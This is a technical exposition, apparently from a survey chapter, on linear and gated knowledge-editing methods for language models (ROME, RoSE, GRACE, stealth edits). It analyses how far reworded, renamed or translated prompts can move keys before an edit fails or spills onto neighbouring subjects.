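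### How far a key can move before an edit is lost

At the key k* + δ, the overlap is u·(k* + δ) = 1 + u·δ. Among all differences of a given length, the one that points directly away from u lowers the overlap most, by ‖u‖ times that length. The overlap therefore stays at or above p_min for every key whose distance from k* is at most

(1 − p_min)/‖u‖

and beyond that distance there are keys that receive too little of the correction. This is an adversarial guarantee, because it covers the worst key in a ball around k*. But it applies to the share of the correction, and the model's answer also depends on the old output Wk, which changes as the key moves. The required overlap may therefore differ from one key in the ball to another.

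If δ has a random direction, it typically changes the overlap by a factor of √d less than the worst-case δ of the same length, where d is the number of entries in the key. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a random δ must be about 80 times as long as the worst-case one to do the same damage. An edit can therefore pass every test with random perturbations and still fail for a small, well-chosen change in the key, if some text can produce that change.

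The largest possible distance comes from the shortest u that satisfies u·k* = 1, which is k*/‖k*‖². This vector points along the edit key and gives a distance of (1 − p_min)‖k*‖. ROME instead minimizes uᵀCu, the mean squared overlap with ordinary keys, so its u is proportional to C⁻¹k*. The two vectors are equal only if k* is an eigenvector of C.

In the two-dimensional example from the derivation of ROME, C has diagonal entries 100 and 1 and the edit key is (10, 1). Leaving out C changes the results as follows:

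| | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Match vector | (0.05, 0.5) | (0.099, 0.0099) |
| Distance from k* to zero overlap | 1.99 | 10.05 |
| Mean squared overlap with ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Overlap of (10, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |

The key (10, −1) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit key. If it comes from a reworded question about the Eiffel Tower, the edit without C works, while the edit with C fails completely. But if it comes from a question about the Louvre, the edit without C makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, and the edit with C correctly avoids this. We can't tell from k* and C which case applies.

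In general, including C multiplies the distance by the cosine of the angle between k* and C⁻¹k*. If κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of C to the smallest, this cosine can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 100 the minimum is 0.198, which the example reaches, and for κ = 10,000 it is 0.02. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports that the eigenvalues of C in language models are very unequal. The loss can therefore be large, but its size for a particular edit depends on the direction of the key.

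No choice of u avoids the conflict when another subject's key is close to k*. Suppose the Louvre's key lies at distance D from k* and must have zero overlap with u. Then u·k must fall from 1 to 0 over that distance, so ‖u‖ is at least 1/D, and the guaranteed distance for rewordings is at most (1 − p_min)D. If p_min is 0.5, the guarantee reaches at most halfway to the Louvre's key. This limit follows from linearity and holds for any rule that adds a fixed correction in proportion to u·k.

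An editor can also make the correction longer, which lowers p_min if v* keeps pointing toward the new answer. *Keys to Robust Edits* points out that compensating for dissimilar keys this way takes large updates that can destabilize the model. Even if p_min fell almost to zero, the guaranteed distance could not exceed 1/‖u‖. A longer correction would also flip the answers of neighboring subjects at a smaller overlap.

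### A ridge between two match vectors

The ridge penalty gives a continuous choice between the two extremes. Minimizing uᵀCu + ε‖u‖² under the condition u·k* = 1 gives

u = (C + εI)⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹k*)

With ε = 0 this is ROME's match vector, and as ε grows it approaches k*/‖k*‖². As in the rotation experiment, ε is the variance of the noise that the editor expects in each entry of a key.

| Ridge ε | Distance to zero overlap | Mean squared overlap | Overlap of (10, 0) | Overlap of (10, −1) |
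|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 7.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 10.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A ridge of 1 increases the distance by almost half and the average disturbance by only a tenth. For any C and k*, a small ridge adds distance with little added disturbance, unless k* is an eigenvector of C. ROME's match vector already minimizes the disturbance, so a slight move away from it adds almost none, while ‖u‖ begins to shrink at once. But low average disturbance doesn't protect each individual key. At a ridge of 1, the overlap of (10, −1) rises from 0 to 0.33, which would be a bad tradeoff if that key belonged to the Louvre.

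Beamforming, which combines the signals of several microphones or antennas to pick out one direction, uses the same mathematics. The usual design minimizes the noise in the output while leaving a signal from the target direction unchanged. Its solution is ROME's match vector, with the target direction as the edit key and the noise statistics as C. Engineers measure the design's robustness by its white noise gain, which here equals 1/‖u‖², the square of the distance to zero overlap. When the gain is too low, small errors in the microphones' positions or sensitivities spoil the output. *Joint Learning of Covariance Estimation and White Noise Gain* (2026) explains that requiring a minimum gain is equivalent to adding a ridge, a multiple of the identity matrix, to the noise statistics.

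*New Designs on MVDR Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (2018) describes two ways of handling an error in the target vector. One protects against the worst error up to a given length and also leads to a ridge. The other treats the error as random and requires the signal to pass unchanged with high probability, which helps when the error's maximum size is unknown. The first corresponds to an adversarial guarantee for an edit, and the second to a distributional one.

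Suppose the worst-case design in the example must give every key within a distance of 2 from (10, 1) at least half the correction. Then ‖u‖ can be at most 0.25. This requires a ridge of about 2.3, which raises the mean squared overlap from 0.50 to 0.64. The key (10, −1) is exactly 2 away, so it now gets 53% of the correction even if the edit should not apply to it.

A ridge that is equal in all directions protects against many changes that rewording may never cause. If the editor has a sample of rewordings, it can replace the identity with N, the second-moment matrix of their keys' differences from k*, which gives (C + εN)⁻¹k* up to scale. This is the idea behind Zou and Lu's treatment of uneven noise. The replacement would help if rewordings move keys in directions other than those that separate subjects. In the example, both kinds of difference lie along the second coordinate, so no choice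 of N can separate them.

AlphaEdit eliminates the large eigenvalues instead of the small ones that Murakami and Aibara eliminated. It keeps the small ones but doesn't divide by them, so it avoids the amplification they cause in ROME. For a first edit, its match vector is Pk*/q, so the distance to zero overlap is √q, the length of the part of the edit key that the projection P keeps. If P removes only a few dozen directions, as Yang and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B, the distance could be close to its maximum, ‖k*‖, unless much of the key's length lies in those directions.

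### Does the second-moment matrix make rewordings fail?

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* argues that editors should drop C. Its method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix, so the match vector for a single edit points along k*. The paper is about several edits to one subject, which RoSE combines into a single value, as MEMIT-Merge does.

The argument compares two lengths. The deviation is the change in the edit's contribution to the layer's output when a question or an instruction replaces the statement used for editing. The tolerance is the length of random noise that the desired value can absorb while the model still gives the new answer with a probability of at least 90% in more than nine trials out of ten. The paper reports these averages for 200 samples from S2RKE, the same-subject test set built by Duan and colleagues, on the instruction-tuned versions of two models:

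| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation with C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation with the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts about one subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Tolerance, one isolated fact | 92.9 | 10.2 |

Dropping C brings the deviation below the tolerance for same-subject edits on Qwen but not on Llama, where the deviation is still 2.2 and the tolerance is 1.7. For isolated edits, the tolerance was about four times the deviation on both models even with C. The larger change in the table is the drop in tolerance when one value has to encode several facts, which C doesn't cause. The paper attributes the wide tolerance of isolated edits to overfitting, meaning that the model tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up.

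Comparing the length of the deviation with the tolerance is only a rough test of whether an edit survives. When one value is written for one subject, the deviation lies along the correction, back toward the old output. The tolerance is measured with noise in random directions, which in a space with thousands of dimensions has only a small component along the correction. A value may therefore withstand random noise of length 23 but fail when it loses a much shorter piece of the correction.

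The paper's mathematical explanation also has a gap. It assumes that k*ᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, on the grounds that changes in wording are unrelated to the subject. But rewording changes the overlap by u·δ, which is k*ᵀC⁻¹δ divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. If the assumption held, rewording would barely change the overlap, and the deviation would be close to zero instead of 26.1.

The paper's own measurements suggest a simpler explanation. On Qwen, keys for different wordings of the same fact had average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92. The paper concludes that the difference δ is minimal, but for two keys of equal length, a cosine of 0.9 means that δ is 45% as long as the key. Nearly all of δ is perpendicular to k*. The perpendicular part has no effect on the overlap with a match vector along k*, so that overlap only drops to 0.9. ROME's match vector points in a different direction, so the perpendicular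 part can affect its overlap. If both versions produce the same correction at k*, the ratio of the two deviations implies that the average loss grows from about 10% of the correction without C to about 15% with it. Both versions still apply most of the correction, provided the subject's name stays the same. Rewording the name changes the key much more.

On 2,000 questions phrased as instructions, RoSE's efficacy on Qwen was 86.7%, compared with 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge, and its success on paraphrases was 63.8%, compared with 52.8%. The gains on Llama were similar. RoSE both drops C and averages over eight wordings of each fact when searching for the desired value. Removing either change lowered both scores, so dropping C accounts for only part of the improvement.

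### Are the keys of different subjects already orthogonal?

RoSE was almost as specific as MEMIT-Merge on these questions, even though dropping C should make an edit less specific. On Qwen, specificity was 63.3% for RoSE, 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge and 64.3% before editing. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* attributes this to the raw keys of different subjects already being nearly orthogonal, which would leave C little to separate. Their average cosine similarity was 0.04 on Qwen and 0.11 on Llama. The Qwen result also held in neighboring layers and in a model with 14 billion parameters.

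Hu and colleagues measured the angles between the keys of 128 facts in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most angles were close to 90 degrees after whitening, but the raw keys showed no tendency toward orthogonality.

The two results can both be right, because Hu and colleagues made this comparison in the last layer, while RoSE's measurements come from the early to middle layers, which editors change and which are therefore more relevant to editing. But RoSE reports averages, and an average near zero can hide a minority of very similar pairs, or positive and negative cosines that cancel. The RoSE paper gives an exception. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and after the model was edited to answer that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it gave Musk for the iPhone 11 too. MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, made the same mistake.

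Whitening can leave unrelated subjects close together in other cases too. *Keys to Robust Edits* searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys that resemble those of CounterFact subjects after whitening, excluding passages that contained the subject's own tokens. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about basketball that ended in "Kobe", and the closest for the BMW Z3 ended in "The Toyota Celica". These matches show that C, which contains only average statistics, doesn't reliably separate subjects that appear in similar contexts. The similarity scores don't measure how much of a correction would reach these keys, because they aren't divided by the squared whitened length of the edit key.

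C would not be redundant even if subjects were nearly orthogonal to each other. ROME and MEMIT estimate C from every token in a text sample, and an edit also acts on every token, including commas and common verbs. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports cosines between subjects' names and tests specificity on other facts. These results don't rule out a small disturbance to ordinary words, which would show up in the quality of longer texts.

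Small positive overlaps also add up over many edits. In the worst case, where all the corrections point the same way, an average overlap of 0.11 produces crosstalk as large as a full correction after about nine edits, and an average of 0.04 does so after 25. In the paper's sequential tests, RoSE's overall score on Llama fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, while on Qwen it still led the other methods after 40. This difference is consistent with the larger cosines on Llama, although the two models differ in other ways, including the much smaller tolerance on Llama. The extra disturbance from dropping C seems worth accepting for better answers to reworded questions when there are only a handful of edits, but it may not be over a long series.

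## Why a reworded question can miss an edit or trigger the wrong one

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should change the answer to every question about where the tower is, without changing any answers about the Louvre. In a linear memory, both requirements limit the overlap p, the share of the correction that a key receives. Yan, Wang and colleagues derived these limits in *Keys to Robust Edits* and measured how far real keys move when the wording changes.

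### Two limits on the overlap

A model chooses between answers by comparing their scores. Suppose that before the edit, "Paris" scores higher than "Rome" by a lead L. Let G be the amount by which the full correction raises the score of "Rome" relative to "Paris". If the effect is proportional to the overlap, a key with overlap p gets a gain of pG, and the model prefers "Rome" when pG is larger than L. The required overlap is therefore

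p_min = L/G

For the edit to work on every rewording of the question, each rewording must produce a key with an overlap above p_min. For the new answer to lead the old one by a margin m, the overlap must exceed (L + m)/G. A margin of 2.2 gives the new answer 90% of the two answers' combined probability.

An unrelated key has its own right answer, which leads "Rome" by some amount L′. If the full correction would raise "Rome" relative to that answer by G′, the right answer survives only while the overlap stays below

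p_max = L′/G′

The proportionality comes from Yan and colleagues' simplifying assumption that the edited layer reaches the output by a single path, an attention layer that carries the value from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. Then G = (w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V r, where w_new and w_old are the output vectors of the two answers, W_V is a weight matrix in the attention layer, and r is the correction. In a real model, the correction also passes through many later nonlinear layers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the most direct path deserves attention first. The formula shows what p_min depends on, but we shouldn't expect it to predict the exact value for a real edit.

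Their published limits look slightly different. They use the similarity kᵀC⁻¹k* without dividing by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, and multiply it by the desired value v*, whereas ROME adds a multiple of r. They also replace G with the largest gain that a vector of the same length could produce. As a result, a rewording must exceed the lower limit for the edit to work, but it can exceed that limit and still fail if the correction points in a poor direction. An unrelated key keeps its answer if it stays below the upper limit, and can still keep it above that limit.

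The right answer for the Louvre is also Paris, so on a single path G′ equals G and only the leads can differ. If the model is equally confident in both landmarks' locations, p_max equals p_min. One threshold then has to separate every rewording about the tower from every question about the Louvre.

### Why a larger correction does not help

The search for v* determines G. If it reaches its target, the new answer has a probability of about 95% at the edit key, which puts "Rome" ahead of "Paris" by at least 2.9. Call this new lead M. The correction has to cancel the old lead and create the new one, so G = L + M and

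p_min = L/(L + M)

With M = 2.9, a fact whose old answer leads by 3 needs about half the correction, and one whose old answer leads by 9 needs about three-quarters. So the more firmly the model holds the old answer, the closer a rewording has to stay to the edit key. (This assumes that the old lead is the same for the rewording as for the edited prompt.)

An editor could try to lower p_min by making the correction longer. Yan and colleagues found that ROME already does something like this in Llama 2 7B, where the values after an edit were much longer than the values before it. But making the correction c times as long divides both p_min and p_max by c. Suppose "Paris" leads by 6 for the Eiffel Tower and by 4 for the Louvre, and G is 10. A reworded question about the tower has an overlap of 0.5, and a question about the Louvre has one of 0.35.

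| Correction | p_min | Answer for the tower (p = 0.5) | p_max | Answer for the Louvre (p = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 0.60 | Paris (missed) | 0.40 | Paris (right) |
| 25% longer | 0.48 | Rome (as intended) | 0.32 | Rome (wrong) |

The correction has to be more than 1.2 times its original length to change the answer for the tower, but less than 1.14 times to leave the answer for the Louvre unchanged, so no length works for both. In general, a suitable length exists only if the rewording's overlap divided by the unrelated key's overlap is greater than p_min/p_max. Lengthening the correction doesn't change this ratio, so if the ratio is too low, an editor has to move the keys or change the match vector.

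### How far keys move in Llama 2

Yan and colleagues measured keys for 100 CounterFact facts in layer 5 of Llama 2 7B. They changed each prompt in three ways: they replaced the subject's name with each of ten alternatives from GPT-4o mini, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", shuffled the tokens of the subject's name, or put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in front of the prompt. They then divided the whitened similarity between each changed prompt's key and the original key by the original key's similarity to itself. This ratio is the overlap for an edit written at the original key.

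Renaming the subject or shuffling its tokens usually lowered the overlap from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Long unrelated context lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. The effect of alternative names varied a lot even for one subject. In a two-dimensional projection of the keys for Slovenia, some lay close to the original and others far away.

Success rates followed the same order. These are results for single ROME edits to facts that the models knew beforehand:

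| | Edited prompt | Renamed subject | Shuffled tokens | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 100.0% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, CounterFact | 99.9% | 71.1% | 14.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, CounterFact | 99.6% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 94.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 92.1% | 44.4% | 4.7% | 68.2% |

The 61% is higher than the overlaps might suggest. If most renamed subjects have an overlap below 0.4 and most edits still carry over to them, p_min must be below 0.4 for many facts. Alternatively, the model may be less confident in the old answer when the name is unfamiliar, which would lower L. Shuffled names are probably a harsher test than normal use. Yan and colleagues also point out that a shuffled name no longer has the same meaning, so it's debatable whether an edit to Slovenia should apply to "ia Sloven".

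Unrelated text can also come too close to an edited subject. In the same paper's search of Wikipedia text, Michael Jordan had a raw similarity of 3,899 with a passage ending in "Kobe", and the American football player Emmitt Smith had one of 8,470 with a list of baseball pitchers. Keys in Llama 2 7B have 11,008 entries, so for edit keys of average whitened length, these scores would correspond to overlaps of about 0.35 and 0.77. The overlaps would be smaller if names have longer whitened keys than ordinary words, which may well be the case.

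If these rough estimates are right, the overlap of 0.35 between Jordan and Kobe Bryant is about as high as the overlap between many subjects and their own alternative names, so no threshold could accept those names and still exclude other subjects like Kobe. But these are extreme cases, because the search picked the closest matches from about 80 million tokens. ROME's specificity on Llama 2 7B was 96.1%, which suggests that ordinary neighbors rarely reach p_max. Yan and colleagues conclude that an edit to Jordan would affect the output for Kobe. Whether it would change any answer about him depends on how much more probable the model makes that answer than the alternatives.

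### Rewording a question and renaming its subject

The largest drops in Llama 2 came from changing the subject's name. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* kept the name and changed the words around it, which may explain its seemingly conflicting result that the keys for different wordings of one fact had cosine similarities of about 0.9.

The two studies also measured different things, cosine and overlap, and a high cosine doesn't guarantee a high overlap, as the earlier two-dimensional example showed. The fairest comparison is with the long-context test, which also kept the name unchanged. In that test the overlap fell as low as 0.2 for some prompts, so keeping the name does not fully protect an edit.

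The effect of rewording a question depends on where the changed words are. Words after the name cannot affect the key, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" receive the same correction. If one of them still gets the old answer, the cause is how later layers use the value, and no change to the match vector would fix it. Words before the name can shift the key by varying amounts through attention. A different name often changes the token at which the model produces the key.

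For the same reason, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" also receives the whole correction. No upper limit on the overlap can protect this answer, so whether it stays the same depends entirely on the choice of v*.

### Edited facts in conversation

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested edits with more realistic prompts in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They edited one CounterFact fact at a time in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, let the model write freely, and checked whether the new or the old answer appeared in its text. The related text in their tests was the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the old answer removed.

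| Prompt | ROME, new answer | ROME, old answer | MEMIT, new answer | MEMIT, old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 99.9% | – | 99.9% | – |
| Equivalent wording | 74.7% | 2.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% |
| Edited prompt after related text | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| Same, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 27.3% |

ROME's 55.7% after related text is far below the 89.8% that Yan and colleagues measured after unrelated text. Part of the gap may come from the studies' different model versions and scoring. But when Ma and colleagues also put a random other subject's profile before the related one, ROME's success fell only from 55.7% to 51.7%, so length alone seems to do little harm. A profile of the Eiffel Tower contains many hints of Paris even without the word, and these can strengthen the old answer through parts of the model that the edit didn't change. The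 lead L then grows, which raises p_min even if the overlap stays the same.

A pronoun causes a different problem because the edit acts at the last token of the subject's name, and the key at "it" is a different vector. The edit can still act where the name appears in the preceding profile, but later layers have to carry the result from there to the end of the question. With ROME, the old answer appeared more often than the new one. As one remedy, Ma and colleagues tested replacing such references with the subject's name, which improved results on average.

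Old answers also came back during ordinary chat. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful MEMIT edits and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each edited fact through related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer and later returned to the old one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. One edit made the biologist Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, and the model became confused about the authorship after recalling his profession. Direct challenges had a larger effect. When a user doubted the new answer, or rejected it and suggested the old one, the model kept the new answer in only 16.9% of cases with ROME and 24.2% with MEMIT.

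*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that researchers usually test edits with no preceding text. It introduces a test set with distracting contexts, called CHED, and an editing method that puts such contexts before the prompt during editing. The method penalizes differences in the model's hidden states across contexts.

Edits to well-known facts held up less well when the prompt was reworded. Ma and colleagues grouped CounterFact subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages and by how many links they have in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Success on the edited prompt stayed high in every group. But on equivalent wordings, ROME's success rate for the most popular subjects was about 14 points below its average when popularity was measured by page views, and about 21 points below when it was measured by links. We would expect this from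 p_min = L/(L + M) if models hold popular facts more firmly.

But the test sets contain many obscure facts. Ma and colleagues found that the unedited Llama 2 rated the "new" answer at least as likely as the old one in 16% of CounterFact records and 43% of zsRE records. For these records, L is zero or negative, and so is p_min, so the new answer can beat the old one even if the question doesn't trigger the edit. Generalization scores that only compare the two answers are therefore inflated, unless the researchers first remove facts that the model doesn't know, as Yan and colleagues did.

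### Questions in another language

A translated question often changes the subject's name and every word around it. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues made edits in English and tested them in four other languages, using the same definition of overlap as here. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on CounterFact. The overlaps are for ROME in layer 20. The other columns are for AlphaEdit, because ROME succeeded on only 50.8% of the English prompts in this setup. The last column converts the average change in log-odds into a factor.

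| Language of the question | Overlap (ROME) | Efficacy (AlphaEdit) | Odds of new against old answer (AlphaEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 97.0% | × 2,600 |
| German | 0.21 | 89.6% | × 100 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 57.9% | × 1.2 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 58.7% | × 1.3 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 54.1% | × 1.2 |

The efficacy column overstates transfer. An edit that changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 will rarely change an answer, so in Chinese, Hindi and Urdu the model probably preferred many of the "new" answers before the edit. The edit transferred to German but hardly to the other three languages.

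Verma and colleagues link the order of the languages to their grammatical distance from English. Spelling may also explain much of it. Most names use the same letters in German as in English, and are often spelled identically, whereas the other three languages use different scripts. Earlier work they cite found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script. Choosing another layer would help German more than the rest, because its overlap peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while Hindi and Urdu stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

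Low overlap is only part of Verma and colleagues' explanation. They also computed the correction that a native edit in each language would have written, and compared its direction with that of the English correction. In every language, the part of the native correction perpendicular to the English one was about 0.9 times as long as the whole English correction. Rescaling the English correction cannot supply this part, which they consider the main barrier to transfer.

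That conclusion seems too strong. The search for v* can stop at any of many vectors that produce the new answer, so two successful corrections may point in quite different directions. The paper's own control on 21 facts suggests this. The perpendicular part was 0.72 even for an English paraphrase, even though ROME edits usually carry over to English paraphrases. It was 0.83 for the reversed statement ("Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y"), the same as for German. Across facts, the size of the whole mismatch was only weakly correlated with how much worse the English edit did than a native one (rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22).

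Verma and colleagues then tried to raise the overlap by retraining layers 16 to 25 so that the same fact would produce similar internal states in different languages. The overlap rose from 0.21 to 0.86 for German, and from between 0.02 and 0.09 to between 0.52 and 0.62 for the other languages. ROME's efficacy rose by 12.5 points in Urdu and 5.9 in Chinese, stayed about the same in Hindi, and fell by 11.5 in German. The researchers take this as evidence that aligned keys are necessary but not sufficient. The evidence is weak because ROME edits succeed only half the time in English, which limits how much success can transfer to other languages. The retraining also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test of reasoning in many languages, by 4 to 8 points.

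### Moving the keys together

Yan and colleagues propose a smaller repair, which leaves the model's own layers as they are. They insert an adapter, a small trained network, between the key and the edited matrix. The adapter replaces k with

k̂ = k + g(k) f(k)

where f(k) is a shift in the key and g(k) is a gate that decides whether to apply it. If the gate's output is below 0.9, the key stays as it was. (Edits that switch on only near a stored key carry this idea further.) The adapter makes the lookup nonlinear, so it can escape the limit on how sharply a linear overlap can distinguish neighboring keys.

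Training moves the keys of renamed subjects toward k*, as measured by whitened similarity. Yan and colleagues had to hold the length of the shifted keys constant, because otherwise the adapter raised the similarity just by making the keys longer. A second term in the loss keeps k* in place so the original edit still works. Training takes only ten steps and does not use the new answer.

They trained the adapter on half of the altered prompts for each fact and tested it on both halves. With ROME on Llama 2 7B, the results were:

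| | ROME | ROME with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Renamed subject, seen in training | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| Renamed subject, unseen | 62.6% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled tokens, seen in training | 13.0% | 59.9% |
| Shuffled tokens, unseen | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| Long context, seen in training | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Long context, unseen | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 94.6% |

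About half of the gain on renamed subjects carried over to names that the adapter had not seen, and about a third of the gain on shuffled tokens. The adapter learns something general about the subject, but also the particular names in its training set. The edit still failed on a quarter of the unseen names, so an editor who wants reliable coverage has to guess in advance what people will call the subject.

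The loss of 1.5 points in specificity is typical for Llama 2, where no method lost more than 1.6. Specificity fell much more on Qwen2 7B, from 95.6% to 91.0% with ROME, from 90.3% to 81.8% with MEMIT, and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET. EMMET also had some of the best results on unseen prompts, with success rising from 70.5% to 89.2% on renamed subjects and from 30.0% to 87.1% on shuffled tokens. An adapter that makes an edit apply to so many unseen variants evidently makes it apply to neighboring subjects as well. Yan and colleagues tested only single edits, so it is unknown how the adapter would behave if it had to gather the keys of thousands of subjects at once.

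## Edits that switch on only near a stored key

A linear edit leaves a key's value unchanged only if the key lies exactly on one hyperplane. A gated edit adds nothing until a key is close enough to a stored one, so it leaves a whole region unchanged. Take the earlier edit at (10, 1), and suppose a gate gives the full correction to every key within a distance of 1.5 and nothing to the rest:

| Key | Share of the correction, ROME | Share of the correction, gate |
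|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the edit key | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (10, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |

A gate also avoids the limit that a neighboring subject places on rewordings, because it can give the full correction to every key that is closer to the edit key than the Louvre's key is. But the correction stops abruptly, so a key at distance 1.51 gets none, whereas a linear edit might still have added enough to change the answer.

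### GRACE: a lookup within a radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, leave the model's weights alone and attach a list of entries to one layer. Each entry holds a key, a value and a radius. The key here is the vector that enters the chosen layer, not the one that enters the second feed-forward matrix. A lookup has three steps:

1. GRACE finds the stored key with the smallest Euclidean distance to the incoming vector.
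2. If that distance is below the key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output.
3. Otherwise the original layer runs as before.

In models that generate text, the replacement happens only at the last token of the prompt. The method uses only the nearest stored entry, so corrections from different edits never add up as they do in a linear memory.

When the model makes a new mistake, GRACE compares the vector for that input with the stored keys. If the vector is far from all of them, GRACE adds an entry with a standard starting radius and finds its value with 100 steps of gradient descent. If the vector is near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the vector is near a key with a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. This keeps the two edits from overlapping, but the older entry can lose rewordings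 it used to cover.

An input whose vector lies outside every radius gets exactly the original output, even if an adversary chose the input. But this guarantee is about vectors, and reading a question isn't enough to tell whether its vector lies inside a radius.

Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits to a 60-million-parameter T5 model. Afterwards it scored 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on questions from its original task, down from 0.72. The edits needed only 137 entries because many shared an answer. When they edited GPT-2 XL to correct 1,392 inaccurate sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, nearly every sentence needed its own entry. Larger starting radii covered more rephrasings that T5 had not seen during editing, but interfered more with unrelated questions.

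### A neuron that detects one prompt

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, build a similar gate out of ordinary network parts. Their method uses the fact that a model normalizes the hidden state before it enters the feed-forward part. Once they undo the learned scaling, every input is a vector of length 1, which they call a feature. The edit then works as follows:

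1. Run the prompt through the model and record its feature τ at the last token.
2. In the first feed-forward matrix, pick the row with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is the neuron that the model will probably miss least.
3. Replace the row with a detector that computes α(z·τ − 1 + θ) for a feature z.
4. Search by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, and write it into the matching column of the second matrix.

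The nonlinear function σ between the two matrices gates the edit by turning large negative numbers into almost zero. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005 and α to 10,000. At the stored prompt, z·τ is 1 and the detector outputs 50. For a feature perpendicular to τ, the detector outputs −9,950, which σ turns into almost zero.

The detector is active when z·τ is at least 0.995, meaning z is within 5.7 degrees of τ. Because the vectors are normalized, this condition covers only a small cap around τ on the sphere, the same region as a GRACE lookup with a radius of 0.1. Without normalization, it would cover everything on one side of a hyperplane, including very long vectors that point in quite different directions.

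Llama and Mamba models have no bias terms, so there is no obvious place to put the constant −1 + θ. Sutton and colleagues replace it with the dot product of the feature and a direction in which all features have nearly the same component. The formula for this direction has the same form as ROME's match vector, with the average feature in place of the edit key. The component must vary very little across prompts. If it is 1% too low for some prompt, the detector's cosine threshold drops from 0.995 to 0.985, and if it is 1% too high, the detector can't activate at all.

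To make many edits, an editor can insert an extra block, the "jet-pack", with one detector and one output vector per edit. The block subtracts the average feature before normalizing, which spreads the features out. Its activation function σ sets negative numbers to exactly zero. The editor can undo an edit by deleting its row and column.

### Does a linear edit touch every input?

Sutton and colleagues argue that every ROME or MEMIT edit "pollutes the latent representation of every input" because the edit acts linearly. They conclude that it seems impossible to guarantee that such edits won't degrade the model, especially when there are many. The overlap equation supports the claim that an edit affects every input, except for inputs whose keys lie on the hyperplane where the overlap is zero. But adding a tiny fraction of one correction to an input's representation rarely changes the model's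 answer. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee of zero effect, but doesn't establish how much harm an edit does.

A single edit does little harm. Sutton and colleagues had the original model continue other CounterFact prompts, then compared how well the edited and original models predicted the resulting text. ROME raised perplexity by 3.6% on Llama 3 8B and 6.8% on GPT-J, while the detector neuron raised it by less than 0.1% on both. Most of the detector neuron's increase came from removing the old neuron in step 2, which affects every input. Only the jet-pack, which removes nothing, leaves the model exactly as it was when no detector is active.

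### How often a random prompt activates the edit

A detector could still be active for the wrong prompts. Sutton and colleagues bound the probability of this using the intrinsic dimension of the features. Let x and y be the features of two prompts drawn independently from the same distribution. The intrinsic dimension at a level δ is

n = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

It is high when two random prompts seldom have similar features. The −1 makes n equal to d for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, with δ = 0. With δ = 2θ(θ − 2), their theorem is

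P(a random prompt activates the edit) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

The proof uses two random prompts. If both activate the detector, each lies within 5.7 degrees of τ, so they lie within about 11.5 degrees of each other. For features of length 1, this is the event in the definition of n, which has probability 2^(−(1 + n)). The probability that both prompts activate the detector is the square of the probability that one does, so taking the square root gives the bound.

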